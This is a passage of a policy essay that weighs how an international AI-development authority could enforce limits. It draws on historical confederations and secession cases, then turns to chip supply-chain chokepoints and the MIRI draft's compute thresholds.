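Agreement on clear limits is still useful even if there is only one chance to act. Members who want to recall their troops or overthrow the authority have to move together, and they can do so when the authority breaks a limit they all recognise. They must act while they still have enough power to win, so the most valuable limits would be on the authority's own chips, weapons and AI development, because members could see the authority exceed them before it became too strong.

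When challenges are rare, Myerson's result holds only for leaders with a strong court. If challengers in his example came once every 500 years instead of every five, a leader with a weak court could recruit nobody against a rival with more than about four supporters, because the threat to withhold help next time would have almost no effect. Leaders with strong courts would recruit about 130 each, since their supporters could act against them without waiting for a challenger. An AI authority that no longer needed its members would be in the same position as the leader with the weak court, unless they could still remove it directly.

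If withholding chips reliably keeps any state from winning the race, members and officials will go on dealing with each other and needing each other's cooperation, as repeated play requires. Threats to stop contributing could then settle ordinary disputes over fees, inspections and the sharing of benefits, even though they could not have stopped the race.

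## Confederations that left exit open and could not enforce

A confederation is a union whose central body relies on its member governments to carry out its decisions. The United States was one from 1781 to 1789, under its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. The League of Nations, founded in 1920 to keep the peace, worked in a similar way. Both placed binding duties on their members but failed to enforce them. The Articles gave no state a legal right to leave, so such a right cannot explain the American failure.

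### What Congress could demand

Congress decided what the union needed and divided the cost among the 13 states in demands called requisitions. The *Articles of Confederation*, as reproduced by the National Archives, made requisitions for troops "binding" and required every state to abide by Congress's decisions. But the state legislatures levied the taxes and raised the soldiers, and Congress had no penalty for a legislature that did neither. It therefore depended on the states for nearly all of its force and most of its income.

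The states failed to deliver food that Congress had requisitioned in February 1780. Congress could then either tax people directly or coerce the states, according to the Journal of the American Revolution's *Coercive Powers Amendment* (2015). In March 1781, a committee that included James Madison proposed letting Congress use the army and navy against states that did not comply, but Congress never sent the proposal to the states.

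Congress instead asked the states for the power to collect a 5 per cent duty on imports, which would have given it an income of its own. Any change to the Articles needed the consent of every state legislature. The request failed in December 1782, according to CSAC's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties*, a page from a documentary history project. Congress tried again in 1783 and, as a concession, proposed that state agents collect the duty rather than national ones. Both attempts failed by one vote, according to Macmillan's *The War Debt and the Newburgh Conspiracy*. Rhode Island blocked the first and New York the second.

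The unanimity rule therefore kept Congress dependent on the states even when 12 of the 13 were willing to change that. The earlier MIRI draft would give each member the same veto over amendments. That veto protects members against an expansion of the authority's powers, but it also lets one member stop the others from strengthening an authority that is too weak.

### What the states paid

The states met roughly half of their quotas in 1781 and 1782, according to the magazine Financial History (2017). A letter to a state governor, reproduced in the online archive Documenting the American South, gives totals for the following years. The indents in the table below were certificates for interest that the union owed its creditors. States could accept them as tax payments and pass them on to Congress in place of coin.

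| Requisitions since September 1782 | Dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Total requested | 11,977,062 | 100% |
| Paid in coin by the end of 1783 | 1,329,009 | 11% |
| Paid in coin from then until June 1786 | 1,382,995 | 12% |
| Paid in indents | 741,806 | 6% |
| Unpaid | 8,523,252 | 71% |

By this count, the states had paid about 29 per cent. The count is somewhat unfair to them because the total seems to include a requisition of 2 August 1786, the last listed in Nourse's *Schedule of requisitions on the several states*, a Treasury document of the time. That requisition was for about $3.8 million, and without it the share paid rises to about 42 per cent. But the states went on to pay only 2 per cent of it, according to Financial History (2015).

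*United States then, Europe now* (Sargent, 2011) explains that the union's debt traded at deep discounts because the union had limited power to tax.

Some states may have been unable to pay. Coin was scarce, and in 1785 Congress asked for $3 million, four times as much as the year before. According to Macmillan's *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays's Rebellion*, towns in New Hampshire said they could not find the money, but the legislatures of New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore the demand. Cain and Dougherty's *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* (1999), a study of the 1786–87 uprising in Massachusetts, concludes that the states had enough resources to fund a national army. Inability was therefore at most part of the reason states did not pay.

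The rest is the free-riding described in the previous section. Dougherty (2000) argues in *Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods* that the requisitions gave a state no reason to contribute. In his model, typically at most one state contributes. The real states contributed more than that, in part because some of them found ways to pay that helped their own citizens. *Financial History* reports that these states, led by Pennsylvania, gave their residents state bonds in exchange for national bonds, then deducted what Congress owed on the national bonds from their requisitions.

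An AI authority would suffer more from partial compliance than Congress did. An army with 42 per cent of its funding can still do part of its job, but if nine of ten states stop racing, the tenth may win.

### Madison's diagnosis

In April 1787, shortly before the convention that drafted a new constitution, Madison listed the confederation's failures in his notes *Vices of the Political System of the United States*. He put unpaid requisitions first and thought the problem was permanent because the states were numerous and independent. States had also exceeded their powers, as when Georgia made war and treaties with Native American nations and Massachusetts raised its own troops. States had broken the union's treaties with Britain, France and the Netherlands, so a single legislature could draw all 13 into a foreign quarrel.

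He traced the disobedience to the lack of any sanction, or penalty, behind Congress's laws. Without one, he thought, the union was really a treaty of friendship between independent states. The drafters had trusted the legislatures to act out of honour and good sense. He gave three reasons why this trust was mistaken:

- Every general measure hurts some members more than others.
- Members exaggerate the inequality, or suspect it where there is none.
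- Members who doubt that the others will comply may refuse to comply themselves, even if all of them would prefer to.

The last reason is the cautious state's problem from the opening section. A penalty would have helped even if no state had been hostile to the union, because it would have let each state expect the others to pay. Bednar (1997), in *Federalisms*, uses a formal model to argue that a union can be unstable even if its members have identical interests and all prefer full compliance to a break-up.

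### Why Hamilton thought enforcement meant war

Alexander Hamilton turned this diagnosis into a general argument in two newspaper essays of December 1787, written to win support for the new constitution. *The Federalist 15* starts from the claim that a law without a penalty is only advice. Either a court or an army can impose a penalty. Courts can make individuals obey, but they need an army to enforce a ruling against a state. If a union's laws apply only to states, every breach therefore either leads to war or goes unpunished.

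In *The Federalist 16*, Hamilton expected that if such a union went to war with defaulting members, several states would usually be in default at once and would defend each other. A large state could also win over its neighbours by warning that their liberty was in danger, or it could seek help abroad. The stronger side would win, whether or not it supported the union, and the first war of this kind would probably end the union.

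So far, *D* in the condition *D* < *A* < *R* has mostly been the power of the strongest single state. If Hamilton is right, it should be the power of the largest coalition that a defector can gather, and an authority just strong enough to defeat the strongest state alone would be too weak.

Hamilton thought the confederation was more likely to end without a war, and believed that this end had already begun. States that had paid would stop paying too, rather than go to war to collect from those that had not. It would also be hard to know when force was justified, since a state in default could always claim it was unable to pay. A majority in Congress could exploit this doubt to punish its opponents and excuse its friends.

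He rejected the idea of a standing army large enough to make the states obey. He thought such an army would create "a military despotism" if it were possible, but that the union could never afford one strong enough to control its larger members. Critics of a strong AI authority raise the same fear of despotism today. His doubt about resources applies to any authority that would have to outmatch the United States or China with its own force.

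Hamilton's solution was to have the union govern individuals through the courts, as the United States has done since 1789. A state legislature can defeat a requisition by doing nothing, or by pretending to act. If federal law applies directly to citizens, the legislature has to obstruct it openly, and he expected judges and the public to resist obstruction they could see.

An AI authority that ordered a government to close a data centre could meet the same delays and excuses that Congress met from the states. If it could instead order the company that runs the data centre, the government would have to intervene openly to keep the site running, which would make defection easier to recognise. But Hamilton's plan also needed local officials who would enforce the union's law, and an American or Chinese court seems very unlikely to enforce an international body's order against its own government's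 wishes.

### A perpetual union that nobody had to leave

Article XIII of the Articles of Confederation declared the union "perpetual", and the Articles had no procedure for withdrawal, but this gave Congress no means of making the states pay. A state did not need to leave, because it could pay nothing and still keep its vote in Congress and its veto over amendments. It had much of the freedom it would have gained by leaving, and it kept a say in what the other states did.

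The legal ban on leaving was less firm than it looked. Madison noted that if the union was a league of sovereign powers, a breach by one member released the others and entitled them to dissolve it. Most states were in breach most of the time, so any state could have made this argument.

The states eventually replaced the Articles by breaking the rule that all 13 had to agree to any change. The new constitution took effect once nine states had ratified it, though only among those that had. Congress could not have resisted. An authority that members cannot legally end may therefore be easy to remove if it depends on them for money and troops.

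### The League's penalties and its exit clause

The League's members had promised much harsher penalties. Under Article 16 of its founding treaty, the Covenant, going to war in breach of promises to seek a peaceful settlement counted as an act of war against all the other members. They agreed to cut off trade and finance with the offender immediately. The League's Council, a smaller body that included the major powers, would recommend how much military force each member should contribute but could not order them to send any.

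In 1921 the League of Nations Assembly, where every member had a vote, adopted resolutions that weakened the boycott promised in the Covenant. Each member would judge for itself whether another had broken the Covenant, and sanctions could begin gradually. The League had no army, and its sanctions now also depended on separate decisions by dozens of governments.

A member could leave the League of Nations on two years' notice, provided it had met its international obligations by then. The League never used this condition to stop a state from leaving, and three major powers left in the 1930s.

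| State | Gave notice | Membership ended | What it did while still a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | March 1933 | March 1935 | Seized Manchuria from China |
| Germany | October 1933 | October 1935 | Announced conscription in breach of the Treaty of Versailles |
| Italy | December 1937 | December 1939 | Conquered Ethiopia and occupied Albania |

None of the three waited until it was legally free of its obligations. Japan's army invaded Manchuria in September 1931, and the League Assembly took until February 1933 to condemn the occupation, by 42 votes to 1. Members imposed no sanctions. Japan gave notice a month later and kept Manchuria. Leaving spared it further criticism in Geneva, but it had already got what it wanted while still a member.

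### Sanctions on Italy

The League made its most serious attempt at enforcement after Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Within four days, the Council found that Italy had broken the Covenant. About 50 governments supported sanctions, which began on 18 November. The sanctions covered arms, loans, nearly all imports from Italy, and exports to Italy of certain goods, such as rubber, tin and some metal ores.

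The League's sanctions on Italy left out oil, coal and steel, and Britain and France kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. The official reason for leaving out those goods was that Italy could buy them from non-members. The United States, which had never joined the League, produced more than half of the world's oil. Britain and France also feared that an oil embargo would lead to war with Italy, whose help they wanted against Germany. In December their foreign ministers secretly agreed on a plan that would have given Italy much of Ethiopia, but it collapsed when the press published it.

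The sanctions therefore worked mainly as punishment. They reduced Italy's export earnings, which would have hurt more each year, but its army could still obtain fuel. An oil embargo would have been closer to denial. In February 1936, the League's experts estimated that an embargo would take effect in three to three and a half months if every supplier took part, or if the United States at least kept its sales at normal levels.

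Italian troops entered Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital, on 5 May 1936, and the League lifted its sanctions in July. If the experts' estimate had also held for an oil embargo begun with the other sanctions in November 1935, Italy would have run short by early March, two months before it won. According to the memoirs of Paul Schmidt, Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini said in 1938 that an oil embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. He may have exaggerated, since Italy held stocks, but the remark suggests that the League left out the measure he feared most.

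Italy's right to leave the League did not protect it from the sanctions. It remained a member throughout and gave notice 17 months after they had ended. Open exit mattered more in Germany's case. Germany's membership ended less than a month before the sanctions began, so it had no duty to take part, and it went on selling Italy coal. But Germany was already breaking the Treaty of Versailles, so a treaty that barred it from leaving the League would probably not have made it join the boycott.

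The League's members were unwilling to risk a war or the loss of an ally to stop Italy. Cutting off Italy's supplies effectively also required the cooperation of a state that had never joined. Barring members from leaving would have solved neither problem.

### What two cases cannot prove

The League of Nations legally allowed members to leave and the Articles of Confederation did not, but enforcement failed under both. An authority can therefore fail even without an exit clause. This doesn't show that exit clauses are harmless, because the two bodies may have failed for different reasons. Congress mainly lacked money, while the League faced great powers that were prepared to fight.

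Both cases were also chosen because they failed. Showing that dependence on voluntary contributions causes failure would require counting the confederations that depended on them and survived. Hamilton compared the United States with other confederacies, but he was campaigning for a new constitution, which gave him good reason to emphasize failures. Even so, he named two ancient Greek leagues that had fared better, and attributed their success to relying less on laws addressed to member states.

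Neither Congress under the Articles of Confederation nor the League of Nations controlled a good that its members needed and could not get elsewhere. The American states could manage without anything Congress supplied, and Italy could buy oil from outside the League. An authority that controlled such a good might be able to stop a defector without an army or unanimous support, but neither case tests this.

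## Unions that could enforce and what became of exit

Athens and its allies founded the Delian League in 478 BC to carry on the war against Persia. Unlike Congress under the Articles of Confederation, Athens could make other members pay their share. Within about a decade, it was also using its fleet to stop them from leaving.

### How Athens came to hold its allies

At first many allies sent warships with their own crews. These ships made up much of the fleet, and an ally that wanted to leave could take its ships home. The alliance had no end date. According to a later Greek account, the allies sank lumps of iron in the sea when they swore their oath, probably to show that the oath would last until the iron floated.

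Many of Athens's allies disliked serving far from home and arranged to pay money instead. Athens spent the money on its own navy, so an ally that later revolted had neither the means nor the experience to fight. Thucydides, in his *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914 edition), blames the allies for this weakness.

The balance can shift after only a few allies start paying instead of serving. Suppose Athens has 40 ships and ten allies have 10 each, and each time an ally switches to paying, the allies lose 10 ships and Athens gains 10. The allies start ahead by 100 ships to 40, but after three switches each side has 70, and after a fourth Athens leads by 80 to 60. In the condition *D* < *A* < *R*, each switch raises *A* and lowers *R*. No single ally has much reason to think that its own switch matters, and paying spares its citizens a campaign.

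Naxos was the first ally that Athens forced back into the alliance, after a siege that a 1919 edition of Thucydides dates to 466 BC. Thucydides does not say whether Naxos had switched to paying money by then, so the payments explain the later cases better than this one. According to a note in another translation of the *History of the Peloponnesian War*, the Greek verb for "revolt" in this passage originally meant something closer to standing aloof or retiring. The allies had thought of this as leaving, but it came to count as rebellion once Athens could prevent it.

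Thasos, a rich island, left the alliance after a dispute with Athens over a mine and mainland trading posts. It had its own fleet, but the Athenians defeated it at sea and besieged it. Thasos asked Sparta to invade Athenian territory, but an earthquake and a revolt kept the Spartans at home, and the island surrendered in the third year of the siege. According to Thucydides, Athens had taken the ships of every ally except Chios and Lesbos by the time it went to war with Sparta in 431 BC.

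Athens used its navy to make members of the Delian League meet their obligations. Thucydides says the main causes of revolt were allies' failures to deliver the money and ships they owed or to provide military service. Enforcement prevented the free-riding that later crippled the US Congress under the Articles of Confederation, but Athens's strictness made allies want to leave, and the navy forced back those that tried. Leaving became possible again only when Athens lost most of its fleet in Sicily in 413 BC. Chios revolted the next year, and others followed.

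Members of an AI authority could make a similar trade if they paid it to run data centres for them instead of keeping chips and engineers at home. Each government would save money, and the authority would gradually acquire its own force without any change to the treaty. Athens, unlike such an authority, was itself a member, so its allies' experience applies most directly to an authority controlled by its strongest member.

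### American secession

The US Constitution let the federal government tax individuals and raise an army but did not mention secession. FindLaw's *Does the Constitution Permit the Blue States to Secede* explains that defenders of a right to secede argued that the states had made a compact as sovereigns and could withdraw from it as they could from a treaty. President Abraham Lincoln answered in March 1861 that no national government provides for its own end in its fundamental law. FindLaw cites the law professor Sanford Levinson, who considers Lincoln's case far from airtight.

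Eleven southern states seceded in 1860 and 1861, mainly to protect slavery from a government they expected to restrict it. The report of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas v. White* (1869) describes how Texas did so. Sixty-one people without legal authority called a convention, which voted to leave, and voters approved the decision by 34,794 to 11,235. When the governor failed to take an oath to the new Confederate government, the convention declared his office vacant.

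The federal army had about 16,000 soldiers at the time, most of them in the West, so it could not have held Texas. By 1865 it had about a million. The federal government paid for them with loans and new taxes on individuals. It later conscripted men directly, although the loyal states also raised many regiments. The seceding states had about 29 per cent of the country's population, and well over a third of their people were enslaved.

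The ability to raise force after the crisis began was therefore the main barrier to exit. An AI authority could have a similar reserve if its treaty let it take over supervised data centres in an emergency. It might then be far harder to overthrow than its peacetime staff and chips would suggest.

The Supreme Court ruled on secession four years after the war. Texas had sued to recover federal bonds that its rebel government had sold, and the Court could hear the case only if Texas was still a state. It held that Texas had never left, because the Articles had declared the union "perpetual" and the Constitution was meant to make it "more perfect". The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Texas v. White (1869)* (2006) remarks that the Court "sided with the victors in the war". A post on the law blog Balkinization (2023) agrees with the historian Kenneth Stampp that, for historians, the legitimacy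 of secession remained an open and perhaps unanswerable question.

The U.S. Supreme Court's judgment allowed no way out of the union "except through revolution or through consent of the States". A state could not lawfully leave on its own, but the states could agree to release it.

The southern states' failed secession left them with less control over their own affairs than they had before the war. In 1867, Congress placed ten of them under military command and refused to seat their representatives until they had written acceptable constitutions and ratified a constitutional amendment. The same federal power freed about four million enslaved people, so preventing a member from leaving a union can protect people from that member's government, though it can also trap them under the central one.

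### A written right in the Soviet Union

Soviet constitutions had promised the republics a right to secede since 1924, which by the 1980s was in Article 72. The right meant little while the Communist Party ruled every republic and could send troops. Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, and about three weeks later the Soviet legislature passed a law on how a republic could use that right.

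Under the law, which Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Law on Secession from the USSR* (1990) reproduces, a republic had to complete several steps:

1. It held a referendum six to nine months after deciding to raise the question, with no campaigning while the vote was under way.
2. Two thirds of all permanent residents entitled to vote had to support secession. Autonomous regions voted separately and could choose to stay.
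3. The Congress of People's Deputies in Moscow set a transition of up to five years, during which Soviet law still applied.
4. In the last year, one tenth of the eligible residents could force another referendum. If support fell below two thirds, the process ended.
5. The Congress had to confirm that the parties had settled every claim before secession took effect.

If the original referendum failed, the republic had to wait ten years for another. It also had to pay to resettle residents who moved away.

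The 1990 law required a yes from two thirds of everyone entitled to vote, so at a turnout of 80 per cent, 83 per cent of those voting had to say yes. Latvia and Estonia held their own polls in March 1991, which Helsinki Commission staff observed (*Referendum in the Soviet Union*, 1991). About 75 per cent of Latvian voters and 78 per cent of Estonian voters chose independence, on turnouts of about 88 and 83 per cent. That was just under two thirds of everyone eligible in each republic, so both votes would have failed under the 1990 law.

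Baltic representatives had rejected the law as soon as it passed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Toughen Secession Rules* (1990). Moscow then cut off most of Lithuania's oil and gas in April 1990, and its troops killed 14 civilians in the Lithuanian capital in January 1991. In March, President Mikhail Gorbachev held a referendum on preserving the union, which the Helsinki Commission considered an attempt to "use democratic methods to undermine the results of democracy".

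In August 1991, hardliners seized power in Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian republic's parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In early September the Congress approved new transitional bodies by 1,682 votes to 43, as the Associated Press' *Text of Law Approved on Soviet Powers* (1991) records. One of those bodies recognised Baltic independence the next day. In December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared that the union no longer existed, although no republic had completed the legal procedure for leaving.

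The Soviet Union still had more than three million soldiers and thousands of nuclear weapons, but it had lost the obedience of its troops and the support of Russia, its largest member. The three Baltic republics had less than 3 per cent of the Soviet population and could not have overcome the central government by themselves. Russia had about half the population, and together with Ukraine and Belarus it had almost three quarters. Once the governments of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus withheld taxes and stopped recognising the central government's orders, it had few means left to enforce them.

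Chechnya confirms how much depended on Moscow's willingness to fight. It was a region within Russia, so Article 72 gave it no right to secede, but it declared independence in 1991. Russia invaded in 1994, lost and withdrew, then invaded again in 1999. The troops came largely from the same army that had not kept the Soviet Union together, but by then a government in Moscow was prepared to use them.

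### Why states may want leaving to be expensive

In all three unions, some members found the difficulty of leaving intolerable. The political scientist Chad Rector explains in *Federations* (2009) why states might accept that difficulty, or even insist on it. In theory, they could get most of the benefits of a federation through an alliance or a customs union. He argues that they federate when looser cooperation would leave some of them open to extortion by their partners, because the vulnerable states refuse to join anything weaker.

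Suppose a small state closes its AI programme and relies on a larger partner's data centres. If the partnership ended, the small state would lose 15 and the larger one only 5. The larger state can then demand better terms by threatening to leave. If a federal constitution added 10 to the larger state's loss from leaving, each would lose 15, and the threat would be much less useful. Rector calls this kind of arrangement contrived symmetry. One of his cases is Australia. Its colonies first tried a loose council, but New South Wales, the richest, never joined. In 1901 they formed a federation that its founding act describes as "indissoluble".

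The theory explains why a weak state would want the exit closed to a strong one, but not why it would want its own exit closed. If it fears that its partners will mistreat it, it has reason to want an easy way out.

An AI treaty could in principle serve both interests by making it easy for states with few chips to leave and hard for states with many. MIRI's draft might do the opposite, since the strongest members could most easily leave with their chips.

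### The case against a right to secede, and the replies

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known argument against a constitutional right to secede. He wrote *Constitutionalism and Secession* (1991) as the Soviet republics were trying to use theirs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that secession may sometimes be morally justified but thought that a legal right to it would damage ordinary politics. Members could threaten to leave whenever they lost a vote, which would raise the stakes of every decision and give them less reason to compromise. He preferred to protect minorities through federalism, courts, individual rights, and checks and balances.

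The philosopher Daniel Weinstock disagreed in *Constitutionalizing the right to secede* (2001). He argued that secessionist movements will exist whatever the constitution permits, so it is better to give them a demanding legal procedure. A leader who only wants concessions would then have to win a difficult vote before the threat of secession gave them much leverage. Canada is the usual example. Its constitution gives Quebec no right to leave, but the country's Supreme Court held in 1998 that a clear majority for secession would oblige the other governments to negotiate. IDEES's *Proceduralizing territorial conflicts in the name of constitutionalism* cites Weinstock and describes this as a way to bring an explosive dispute under law. Skoutaris (2024) adds that the International Court of Justice found no general ban on secession in international law in its Kosovo opinion.

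Weinstock's reply is persuasive as long as a determined majority can complete the procedure. The procedure in the Soviet law gave the centre so many chances to stop a republic from leaving that the republics ignored the law.

Another reply is that members will use exit as a threat, and that some unions need them to. *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession* (Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner, 2025) models two states that produce more together than apart. In each round, one state controls policy and proposes how to divide the output. The other can accept, refuse and cause a deadlock, or, if the union allows secession, leave. The stronger state controls policy with probability *p*. Each state loses *c* in a deadlock and *s* if one of them leaves, where *s* is less than *c*. *T* is what the two states together gain in each round by agreeing instead of deadlocking.

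The weaker state will join a union without a right to secede only if

*p* ≤ 1 − *c*/*T*.

If the union includes that right, it will join if

*p* < (*T* − *c*)/(*T* − *c* + *s*).

Suppose each state produces 10 alone, the two produce 24 together, *c* is 3 and *s* is 1. Then *T* is 10. The weaker state will join without a right to secede only if *p* is at most 0.70, but with that right it will join at any *p* below 0.875. If *p* is 0.8 and both states discount the next round by 10 per cent, they can expect the following.

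| Arrangement | Stronger state, per round | Weaker state, per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay independent | 10 | 10 |
| Union without a right to secede | 15 | 9 |
| Union with a right to secede | 13.9 | 10.1 |

The weaker state refuses the closed union because the stronger one could later pay it just enough to avoid a deadlock. A right to leave forces the stronger state to offer more, so both states gain and neither secedes. But this works only if leaving is easy enough, and in this example the weaker state stays out again if *s* rises to 1.75.

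Leventoglu and colleagues cite the constitutions of Burma and Ethiopia, where smaller peoples demanded a right to secede before they would accept a union with a dominant group. These cases support their claim about how such rights arise better than the claim that the rights protect anyone. Burma's army seized power in 1962 and abolished the constitution that contained the right. The model also assumes that a state that secedes goes back to producing 10 by itself, whereas a state that left an AI agreement might defeat its former partners.

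The historical record does not settle the debate. *From Catalonia to California*, a study of constitutions from 1789 to 2015, finds that explicit rights to secede are very rare today and that most countries that adopted one have broken up. The right may not have caused the breakups, because governments tend to grant it when a union is already fragile. Ginsburg (2019) reports from the same research that secessionists attract support where a constitution leaves the question unclear. They are no more likely to succeed, but violence is greater, a pattern that American secession fits.

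A compromise would be to penalize members for leaving. *Making exit costly but efficient* shows with a formal model that a penalty adjusted to circumstances can lead members to leave only when leaving makes everyone better off overall. For an AI authority, the penalty could be low if officials had abused their power and high if a state wanted to leave so it could race, but independent auditors would have to establish which was the case.

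### The European Union as a test

The European Union (EU) has no army, yet it enforces many of its decisions. Its law applies directly to people and companies through national courts, much as Hamilton wanted for the United States. It can also fine governments and withhold funds from them. In October 2021 the EU's top court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for defying its order to suspend a disciplinary body for judges. Poland refused to pay, so the European Commission deducted the fines from Poland's EU funds. In December 2022 the member governments froze about €6.3 billion meant for Hungary because of concerns about corruption and the rule of law.

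These measures had some effect. Poland replaced the disciplinary body in 2022, but the wider dispute over its courts continued until voters changed the government the following year.

Article 50 of the EU's founding treaty lets members leave. The United Kingdom voted to do so in June 2016, gave notice in March 2017, and left in January 2020. Since the end of that year it has set its own tariffs and most of its own rules, although Northern Ireland still follows many EU rules on goods. The exit was effective, but it came at a considerable economic cost. Sunstein's worry about threats also proved reasonable. Before the referendum, the British government used the possibility of leaving to win concessions from the other members. Those concessions lapsed when voters chose to leave anyway.

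The EU is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a union can enforce its rules only by closing the exit. It can penalise members that are free to leave because it controls benefits they value, and they have to accept the penalties to keep those benefits. As in the federal model, its power to deter is limited because a member can leave instead of paying. Even Poland's fine came to less than 0.1 per cent of its national income over a year.

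The remaining members also had only a modest stake in Britain's departure. They lost trade and budget contributions, but nothing Britain could do outside the EU threatened their survival. If Britain had left to build a weapon that could disarm them all, they might have tried to stop it with their own armies, even though the EU itself could not have used force. The EU shows that a union can enforce its rules and still let members leave when no departing member could win a decisive race, but it has never had to deter one that could.

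### The exits that people forget

Several unions let members leave without a war. These departures come to mind less easily than wars of secession, which leave monuments and a large body of writing.

| Departure | Force the centre could have used | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Norway from its union with Sweden, 1905 | The Swedish army | Both sides mobilised troops, then agreed on terms |
| Jamaica from the West Indies Federation, 1962 | One small regiment | It left after a referendum, and the federation dissolved |
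| Greenland from the European Communities, 1985 | None | It left after a referendum and negotiated fishing terms |
| Slovakia from Czechoslovakia, 1993 | A joint army | Czech and Slovak leaders agreed to divide the country |
| Montenegro from its union with Serbia, 2006 | A joint army, mostly Serbian | 55.5 per cent voted to leave, just above the 55 per cent required |

In three of these cases the centre, or the stronger partner, had an army it could have used. An army evidently stops a member from leaving only if the government that controls it also thinks the member is worth fighting to keep, as Athens and Lincoln did.

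Looking only at attempts to leave would mislead in the other direction. Where the centre is strong and clearly willing to fight, discontented members may never try to leave, so the unions that are hardest to leave may have neither wars nor departures. Some attempts also fail without a war. About two thirds of voters in Western Australia chose to secede in 1933, but the British Parliament declined to consider their petition and the state stayed.

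Leventoglu and colleagues describe a further distortion, which they call survivor bias. If states will join a certain kind of federation only with a right to leave that they can trust, and nobody can make that right credible, the federation never forms. The federations that exist are therefore mostly ones whose members did not need the right, or ones that a conqueror put together. Treaties are different because sovereign states can leave them more easily, and about 60 per cent of the 142 treaties in one sample have an exit clause. An AI authority would begin as a treaty, so states that insist on a way out would probably have to be persuaded to join. If it later acquired the force of a federation, those states would belong to a kind of union they would have refused to form.

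## Stopping a defector by controlling chips and their supply

Unlike the League of Nations or Congress under the Articles of Confederation, an AI authority might control something a defector could not get elsewhere. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, and very few companies can make them. If those companies stopped supplying the defector and its existing chips stopped working, its project would fail without any fighting, so the authority would be denying the defector a frontier model rather than punishing it.

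### Who could withhold chips

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can cut others off. The AI chip supply chain has several. In 2025 the American company Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues. Nvidia has no advanced factories, so it sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which had around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors. Probably only two or three TSMC plants could run the manufacturing process used for most AI chips.

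TSMC prints circuits with lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate that market. Operators install the finished chips in data centres, which may be in a different country from the chips' users.

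The times in the table are rough estimates and depend on how much the defector has stockpiled.

| Stage | Who could cut supply | When a defector would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The United States | Within weeks, when ordered chips stop arriving |
| Lithography machines | The Netherlands, and the United States through American parts | After months if ASML stops servicing machines, after years if it only stops selling them |
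| Fabrication | Taiwan, and the United States through American tools | Within a few months, once chips already in production have arrived |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea and the United States | When stocks run out, if the defector makes its own chips |
| Data centres | The country where the data centre stands | Within hours if the defector rents chips abroad, never if it keeps them at home |

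A single government can stop chip production if it controls a stage that has no substitute. The Netherlands, for example, could prevent a state from building an advanced chip factory even if every other country wanted to help. An oil embargo, by contrast, can fail if one large supplier doesn't join.

The effect of a supply cutoff depends on the defector. Losing access to lithography machines would not affect a state with no chip factories. China's growing chip industry could replace some of Nvidia's chips, but it could not easily replace the machines and memory needed to make better ones. Cutting off the United States would require Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to act against their ally. The United States could retaliate by withholding the California-made light sources used in ASML's EUV machines.

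An authority would own none of these stages, so it would have to rely on others to restrict supply. A further difficulty is that Taiwan could not easily sign a treaty, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for nuclear inspections, in which Taiwan is outside the NPT but admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

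Stopping new supply leaves the defector with the chips it already has, which remain useful for a few years. Suppose a state has a million chips and expects half a million more over the next year. If supply is cut off completely, it will still have two thirds of the computing power it had planned for. If its breakout time is 12 months, the cut-off may delay the project but probably will not stop it. An authority therefore also needs some control over chips after delivery.

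### What the MIRI limits mean

The MIRI draft would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither.

The draft also bars members from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in training under the drafters' optimistic assumptions. At that speed, the limits work out as follows.

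| H100s working together | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours |

Real training is slower than the table's speed. The Chinese company DeepSeek took about two months to train its V3 model on some 2,000 chips, a run of roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the table's speed, it would have taken 17 days.

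The limit of 16 chips makes secret training impractically slow, but a member with a large monitored data centre could cross the training limit within hours of expelling the inspectors. Crossing that limit would not give the member superintelligence, because the drafters set it well below the level they consider dangerous. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Members could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

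Two years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹ FLOP. The treaty would also ban possessing or using models above the ceiling, so owners would have to switch off many systems that people already rely on. The MIRI draft avoids this disruption, but a defector would start with better models than under Miotti's treaty.

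Better algorithms would weaken any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for four years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 1.2 × 10²², and 16 H100s could train it in nine days. The draft restricts research and also lets the head of the technical body change the limits immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous.

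### Finding chips and checking their use

Members would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find every cluster above the limit, register it and place it in a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared building and use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do.

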